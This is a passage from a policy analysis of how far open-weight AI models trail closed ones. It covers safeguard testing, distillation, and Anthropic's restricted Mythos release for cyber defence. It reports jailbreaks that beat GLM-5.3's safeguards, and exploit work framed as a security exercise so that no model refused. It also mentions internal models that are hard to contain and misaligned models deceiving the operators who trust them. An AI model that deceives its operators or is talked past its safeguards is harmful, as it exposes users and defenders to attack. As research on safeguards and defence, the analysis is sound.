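By that standard, even the best result so far is preliminary. The longest attacks on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of about $3 an hour per chip. Wallace and colleagues assumed a budget at least 10,000 times as large. The filtered models resisted these small attacks better than their rivals did, but nobody yet knows how they would fare against a well-funded group.

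A convincing test would meet these conditions:

1. The developer uses the safeguard on a model close to the open frontier and shows that general ability has not suffered.
2. Outside teams with million-dollar budgets try to defeat it over several months. They combine methods, including ones that need no training, and give the model relevant documents.
3. Other testers fine-tune the model on ordinary business data, repeating each run several times to allow for luck.
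4. In laboratory trials, volunteers do no better with the altered model than with a search engine.

The test would have to finish before release, and it would need much longer than the two weeks that Z.ai took before publishing GLM-5.3. A safeguard that passed could still fail later, since attacks improve and computing gets cheaper. It has to last as long as defenders need, which in biology means years, so testers would have to repeat the attacks on the published weights each year and report the lowest cost at which anyone succeeded.

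Safeguards against misalignment need a different test, because the main danger is that fine-tuning will damage them by accident. Researchers would measure a model's honesty and its willingness to accept correction or shutdown, fine-tune it for many ordinary purposes, and measure again. If neither trait changed across many models and repeated runs, a leading developer's alignment methods could survive ordinary fine-tuning by other people. Domingues and colleagues designed their benchmark so that others can add behaviours, and acceptance of oversight would be a good addition.

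## Whether the lag will last

The lags measured in 2026 are between models that already exist. Whether the lag will still be about six months when a catastrophic ability first appears depends on what keeps open models behind and how they catch up.

### Computing power

Open developers have far less computing power than the leading closed companies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese open developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

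A gap that large should leave followers further behind than they are. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the cost of training a model with a given ability falls to a third each year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then reach the leader's level after

log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1 years

A six-month lag corresponds to a gap of only 1.7 times, so followers must be making up a factor of nearly six in other ways. If costs fell to a sixth each year instead, the factor would still be about four. Both figures are rough, partly because closed companies use some of their computing power to serve customers. But Epoch AI's data on individual models suggests that followers need less training computation. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the score GPT-5 had reached eight and a half months earlier, with about a seventh of the training computation that Epoch speculatively estimates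 for GPT-5.

American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, while American companies are building data centres that will each cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI therefore thinks the capability gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may be widening. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of having Nvidia chips that the controls cover.

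### Copying and further training

Followers can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI points out that none of these narrows the gap unless it helps followers more than leaders. Inventing methods probably does not help followers more, since the richest companies can hire the best researchers and run the most experiments.

Copying helps somewhat more. After OpenAI released o1, several other companies built reasoning models within months, some with far less computing power. But leaders read open developers' papers too. A follower that began a new training run on the day a closed model was released would need perhaps three months to finish it, and the leader would have made further progress by then.

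Further training of an existing model can be faster. Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after GLM-5.2. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company reports that both models share a base and that every gain came from post-training, the stages after pretraining. However, the published sizes show GLM-5.3 with less than half as many parameters as GLM-5.2, so the model card or the published sizes may be wrong. According to Axios, Z.ai had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Its hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected, so an open developer may not know in advance that its next model will catch up in a dangerous capability.

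### How much distillation contributes

People now use "distillation" to mean training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese developers doing it with American models, in breach of the terms of use.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot AI, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese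 lab of distilling models*.

These counts show that Chinese companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They called distillation the core of these companies' development, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Some of the report's details are inconsistent. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were not released until August and September 2025.

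Epoch AI estimates that distillation might cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but calls the evidence "patchy". The evidence includes Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, though distillation was only part of its training method. It also includes a set of smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1.

| Score (per cent) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
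|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled model, 32 billion parameters | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled model, 7 billion parameters | 92.8 | 49.1 |

Mathematical skill transferred to a small model much better than performance in science did. The benefit also varies between tests of the same subject. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the worked solutions of three closed models. It scored between 52 and 55 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 3 per cent for a version trained only on questions and final answers. On the harder MATH test, the scores were 12 to 16 per cent and 11 per cent respectively.

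None of this measures how much distillation helps a model at the open frontier. Measuring that would require training two large models identically except for the distilled data, and a company has little reason to pay for the second.

Sceptics think distillation has only a small effect. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Lambert argues that distillation from American models contributed to Kimi K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that outputs from frontier models give a good start on reasoning but are not the main driver of Chinese progress. The release dates give the sceptics some support. The agencies say that Moonshot AI extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3. Fable 5 could therefore have influenced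 only the last stages of training, though Moonshot AI could also have learned from older Claude models.

The number of exchanges doesn't track success either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, lists 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and 150,000 for DeepSeek, but Moonshot AI had the strongest open model of the four. This is weak evidence because the figures are Anthropic's lower bounds and cover different periods. SCSP also accepts that benchmark data cannot separate a company's own progress from gains due to distillation.

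Hacking is the closest thing to a natural experiment, because Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests and so keep its models' answers out of other developers' training data. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on exploits. But a month later GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on exploits, after practising on hacking tasks. The agencies allege that its developer, Z.ai, had distilled GPT-5.5 by then, so practice may not be the only cause. The result still suggests that a developer can teach a model a dangerous skill through practice, even without answers from another company's model.

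The effect of losing distillation depends heavily on how much it saves. If it cuts a follower's costs threefold, losing it would add between seven months and a year to the lag, by the earlier calculation. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, in Interconnected, a different newsletter from Lambert's, predicts only a temporary setback, mostly for the smaller independent companies, because Chinese data suppliers would fill the gap. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Losing distillation seems likely to add some months to the lag, but followers would keep catching up.

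### Defences against distillation

The American agencies recommend that companies detect suspicious accounts, share what they learn, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. *Antidistillation is Cheap*, a November 2026 paper, tests a similar idea by having the stronger model write in a style chosen to make its answers less useful for training. The method doesn't need a second model to rewrite the answers.

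A serious developer follows distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this later stage undoes much of the protection such defences provide. Showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning worked against student models trained on the summaries alone, whose gains disappeared after reinforcement learning. Student models kept their gains if the researchers first expanded the summaries into full reasoning. These experiments used small models. A defence may still be worthwhile if it raises a follower's costs without stopping them.

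Developers are also increasingly distilling from open models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects this to continue, which would remove the need to distill from Claude or GPT. A closed company could then slow the first developer to match a new ability, but not later ones, who could distill from that developer's published model.

### Jumps by closed developers

Companies with closed models sometimes advance much faster than usual. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking (90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of Mythos Preview's jump was in building exploits. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because companies also spent far more looking for them once they had the model.

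If open models had stayed on their old path, four to seven months behind the trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to reach Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came close in four months. Open developers evidently made a jump too, possibly because Anthropic had shown that it could be done. In May, Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch's October estimate of the lag was at the bottom of that range, and the lag was shorter in Anthropic's own exploit tests.

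Cloutier and colleagues think this is the normal pattern. A closed company finds something new and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did. They estimate that open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable agent. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but three eras are too few to establish that, and the last figure rises to six months if the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead. Their measure also stops when an open model matches the first closed model of an era, and by then newer closed models are ahead.

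### Models that companies do not release

A developer can have a finished model for months before releasing it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Cloutier and colleagues guess that Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public got a version of it as Claude Fable 5. If delays of four to seven months are typical, a six-month lag between public releases could mean a lead of ten months or more, counted from when the first system finished training. Open developers also delay releases, which offsets part of that extra lead.

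The gap may have grown since. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Rivals cannot distil models they cannot query, so keeping these models internal also slows rivals down.

A longer lead is useful only if the company can use it. According to the same report, many employees doubt that these models can be released safely, and the companies have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. In the condition T < L, the hidden months increase L, but T also increases if a developer cannot trust its own model. Two companies in this position also have little lead over each other.

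### The same months at a faster pace

If progress on Epoch AI's general index nearly doubled in speed again, as it did in 2024, and the lag stayed at six months, open models would be much further behind in ability.

At the recent rate of 14 points a year, six months is worth 7 points, a little less than Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Five points have roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model can finish, so the closed frontier can handle tasks about

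2^(7/5) = 2.6 times as long

as the open one. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the same six months would be worth 14 points, and the ratio would be

2^(14/5) = 7 times.

This would help a leader that uses its systems for safety research or to guard against a follower's AI, because its advantage in ability would be greater, but it would not help a vaccine programme, which would still have six months. The length of the lag might also change. Epoch AI expects leading companies to speed up their own research by running more of the best AI systems than anyone else can, which would lengthen the lag. But if better algorithms spread quickly and made every level of ability cheaper to reach, followers would reach each one sooner.

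### Open developers that stop publishing

An open frontier exists only while capable developers choose to publish their models, and several have changed their minds about doing so. Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that open models were the right path for Meta, but in April 2026 Meta offered its Muse Spark model only through its own service, though it planned to "eventually" publish versions of its new generation. Alibaba still publishes many Qwen models but has kept its strongest ones closed, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max. Baidu moved the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success.

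These decisions measurably affect the lag. On Epoch AI's index, Muse Spark scored 154.6 in April, about three points above Kimi K2.6, the best open model of that month. At 14 points a year, three points equal nearly three months, so the lag that spring would have been that much shorter if Meta had published the weights.

Z.ai's more limited restraint only delayed the release of GLM-5.3. During two weeks of extra testing, the company gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, and it then published the weights on 28 August. The licence allows anyone to fine-tune the model. It requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

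A month later, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the published model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result fits what other testers found with earlier Chinese models. The review may have caught problems that outsiders don't know about, but it did not produce lasting safeguards and lengthened the lag by only two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

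At that point GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied as the best open models on the Intelligence Index, so the lag would have been the same if either company had kept its model closed. The lag would grow sharply only if most of the leading Chinese developers closed their models at about the same time, for example on their government's orders.

### The leader's lead over closed rivals

Open-weight models trail closed models by longer than any one closed company leads the next. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023. No later model has stayed there much longer than the three months that OpenAI's o1 did. A company can keep its lead by replacing its own record-holder with a newer model, as OpenAI has often done, so it helps to compare two companies directly. Epoch refits its index as new results arrive, so the scores here differ slightly from earlier ones.

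| OpenAI model | Score | First Anthropic model at about that level | Score | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.3 | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 47 |

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic was therefore two or three months at most. Anthropic's lead in hacking in April was longer, at about four months if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 three, although the wide intervals make this very uncertain. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open and closed together, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

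If the nearest closed rival is careless, a careful leader has only two or three months before a careless developer catches up, long before an open model does.

### Signs that the lag is changing

A single release can be misleading. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that progress comes in steps and that any forecast of the lag depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up research. The signs in the table would be meaningful only if they persisted over several open and closed releases.

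| Where to look | The lag is widening if | The lag is closing if |
|---|---|---|
| Private tests of general ability | No open model matches Claude Fable 5.2 within about six months of its release | Open models match new closed ones within two or three months |
| AISI's hacking tests | The estimate rises above seven months | It falls below four |
| Spending on computing power | Closed companies pull well beyond ten times what open developers spend | Chinese chip production or rented chips narrow the ratio |
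| Release decisions | Moonshot AI or Z.ai keeps its best model closed | Meta or Alibaba publishes its best model |
| Access to closed models | Chinese progress slows after closed companies cut off distillers or withhold their best models | Chinese models keep pace anyway |

The last row would also help settle the argument about distillation. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models internal for a year and open models still advance at the present rate, the sceptics will have been largely right.

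## What a lead has bought: the restricted release of Claude Mythos

A lag of several months protects people only if defenders can use it in time. The clearest real test began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before criminals had a similar model. This is the version of the leader-only view in which the leader helps defenders prepare before followers catch up.

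### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers.

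In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group brought in industries the launch had mostly missed, such as power, water and health care. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. On that estimate, the roughly 200 participants were at most one in a thousand of those who would need them.

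OpenAI set up a similar but less restrictive programme. It released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, and *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a specialised version on 7 May. CyberScoop describes three tiers. Anyone can use the standard model, security professionals can apply for Trusted Access for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and GPT-5.5-Cyber is for specialised work under controlled conditions. OpenAI also started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source projects fix reported flaws. More than 30 projects had joined, including Python and cURL, according to ITPro.

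Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach in October, when it opened a programme that qualifying security professionals can apply to join. The programme has three levels of access, and Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of high or critical severity.

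Mozilla has the best-documented success. It used an early version of Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, released in April. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Across all Firefox versions, it shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026).

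Open-source projects had a much harder time. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 of them and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

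Anthropic publishes a running count of the open-source flaws it reports, of any severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Projects | Flaws patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 281 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 680 | 629 | 12% |

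Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. The backlog grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500. At 23 fixes a week, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

Maintainers may have started fixing flaws faster recently. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks software flaws, counted 202 fixes five months into the project. If its count is comparable with Anthropic's, maintainers made about two-thirds of the fixes in the last two months, and at that rate they would need a little over a year and a half to clear the backlog. Anthropic's count also misses some unannounced fixes, and many of the flaws are minor. Even so, most of the reported flaws were still open when comparable open models arrived.

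A shortage of people seems to have slowed the repair of flaws more than a shortage of AI. Companies using Claude Security, a code-checking product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Anthropic says these companies were repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. This weakens an argument Z.ai made when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company said open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed companies controlling them. Small security teams may well need the tools, but many open-source maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

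### How much of this Mythos explains

Software makers published many more serious flaws after the launch. Epoch AI tracks 21 large vendors and open-source projects, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Linux. It reported that they published 142 per cent more high- and critical-severity flaws than the 2025 baseline in April, and 262 per cent more in May. In June they published about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

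The rise shows that defenders were finding and disclosing many more flaws. It does not show how many remain, because nobody knows the total. It is also hard to say how much of the rise was due to the model rather than the money and attention that came with it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objects that Anthropic withholds details that outsiders would need to check its figures.

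Epoch AI's middle position, that the model's clear advantage was in building exploits, fits Mythos Preview's results on cURL, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If ordinary models could have found most of the 10,000 flaws, defenders needed funding and staff more than exclusive access. The restriction would still have had a purpose, because it kept criminals from using the model to build exploits cheaply while defenders repaired the flaws.

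### When comparable closed models went on sale

GPT-5.5 became generally available about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Its hacking ability was close to that of an early version of Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI found that the Mythos Preview version given to Glasswing partners was much better at building exploits. Anthropic released the public version of Mythos, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, so defenders had exclusive access for about two months.

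A week before that release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. That month's export-control order soon took Fable 5 off sale, and it also covered Mythos 5, the restricted version. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the government restored Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted American organisations on 26 June, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Partners may have kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout. But a head start that depends on one company's service can also end when a government intervenes, and foreign partners had less claim to an exception.

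Anyone misusing either company's models still faced filters and account bans, an obstacle that open models of similar ability later removed.

### What an open model did to Firefox

Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 build attacks from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. A person only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer, which could include saved passwords.

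The low price excludes the preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. They presented the task as a security exercise, and neither the model nor any company hosting it refused. The failed attempts on Google Chrome also used about $100,000 of computing.

The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Mozilla had been using Mythos Preview since the spring, so about six months of searching with a stronger model had missed at least one flaw useful to attackers. Google was also a Glasswing partner, so early access alone cannot explain why Chrome withstood the attacks and Firefox did not.

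Mythos Preview had already shown the same ability. In June, Anthropic reported that the model had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. It finished all eight Windows exploits within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek. Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90 per cent of an organisation's machines, and the restarts that complete the installation are not forced until day 11. By September, the ability that Anthropic had reported in a restricted model in June was available in a free one, although the two Firefox experiments had different designs.

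Glasswing could not have removed this danger, because attackers can use each published fix to locate the flaw it repairs, and finding more flaws means publishing more fixes. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix becomes public just after one release and ships in the next, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has up to five days to use it, plus however long users take to update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and getting them to users faster, both of which software makers can do without a better model.

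### The timeline

If the lag is the four to seven months that AISI measured in hacking, an open model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | 0 |
| About 23 April | OpenAI puts GPT-5.5 on general sale | 16 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations | 56 |
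| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public | 63 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 143 |
| 4 November | Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests. Its weights were public 143 days (4.7 months) after the announcement, near the early end of the range. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that comparable models "have now arrived". Kimi K3.1 Pro followed at the late end of the range, and Moonshot AI's early benchmark results suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. By December, anyone with about $1,000 for computing and some technical skill could attempt work that had required access to a restricted model in April.

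On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, which meant December at the earliest. One company published a near match in under three months, so a defender who planned around Anthropic's forecast would have been late.

### Whether protection arrived in time

Defenders started at different times, so the 143 days did not apply to everyone. Some launch partners had the model from late March, about five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 became public. The power, water and health organisations that joined on 2 June had 87 days. Organisations outside both companies' programmes had no head start of their own and depended on their suppliers to send them updates.

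| Defenders | Time with the model before GLM-5.3's weights came out | Evidence of protection | Ready in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser makers | About five months | Hundreds of fixes in Firefox, but GLM-5.3 broke six later releases; attacks on Chrome failed | Partly |
| Large software vendors | About five months | Record numbers of published flaws; how many customers installed the fixes is unknown | Unclear |
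| Open-source projects | Depends on when Anthropic reported each flaw | 12% of reported flaws patched by 2 November | No |
| Power, water and health organisations in the June group | 87 days | Anthropic's updates give no figures for fixes | Doubtful |
| Organisations outside the programmes | None | They rely on suppliers' updates | Mostly no |

The organisations at the bottom of the table are also the slowest to install updates. Most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that companies have not yet patched, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains. Staff have to test each update first in case it crashes something, and many updates require taking a system offline, which a hospital or water company cannot easily do. Software makers can therefore release fixes on time while their users remain exposed.

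No catastrophe had followed by the end of October, two months after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. The Black October flaws that month included some in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. Lambert cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain, and reads it as a sign that the system was working. The number of published flaws was still rising steeply. These facts are consistent with defenders finding old flaws quickly, but also with attackers being about to overtake them. The lack of a disaster does count against the most alarming predictions from April, but two months is a short time to test them.

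Counting every fix in the table above equally would be too generous, because a single unpatched flaw in widely used software can matter more than hundreds of repaired ones. The public counts don't show how serious each flaw is.

### Why software is a favourable case

Computer security suits this strategy unusually well. A maintainer who receives a report can reproduce the flaw, repair it and check that the exploit no longer works. Software owners usually want the repair, and one update can protect millions of people. The repair also works whichever model an attacker uses. Even so, most open-source flaws were unpatched after seven months.

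Defenders have no comparable flaw to patch when someone else runs a misaligned system. Suppose a company downloads an open model, fine-tunes it carelessly and lets it manage its servers and payments. If the model deceives the company, it does not need to break in, because the company has already given it the passwords. Project Glasswing therefore offers some protection against an AI system that has to break into other networks, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, but almost none against one that its operator trusts.

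The programme also gives little guidance on how much a few months' lead would help in biology, where the main defences take years to build. A leading developer whose model could help amateurs make a pathogen might give vaccine makers early access, but an extra five months would cover only a small part of the work.

### What would show the strategy working

Anthropic's dashboard counts flaws that maintainers have patched, but a better measure would be the share of serious flaws repaired on at least 90 per cent of affected machines by the day a comparable open model appears. Software companies can often see which versions their customers run, so many could report this figure without revealing details that would help attackers. Hospitals and utilities would need to publish separate figures, because cloud companies would dominate a combined average.

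Independent researchers could be paid to test directly whether the head start made software harder to attack. They could give GLM-5.3, the new open model, the same budget to attack Firefox 148, which predates the Mythos fixes, and a current version, with all published fixes withheld from the model. If the current version cost ten times as much to break, the head start would have provided real protection. If the costs were about the same, the 271 repairs in Firefox 150 would have made little practical difference. The researchers would also need to test software the model had not seen in training, because memorised code could distort the result.

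Investigators could also measure what share of real break-ins used flaws that a participant had already found but nobody had fixed. A high share would mean the leader found the right flaws but repairs were too slow, so the next programme should spend more on maintainers and on installing fixes. If the share were low, attackers would be finding flaws the defenders had missed, and a longer head start or a stronger model might help.

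The simplest warning sign is the backlog of unrepaired serious flaws. If the strategy is working, the backlog should be shrinking well before the next restricted ability reaches an open model, but according to Anthropic's figures, the backlog in open-source software tripled between May and November.
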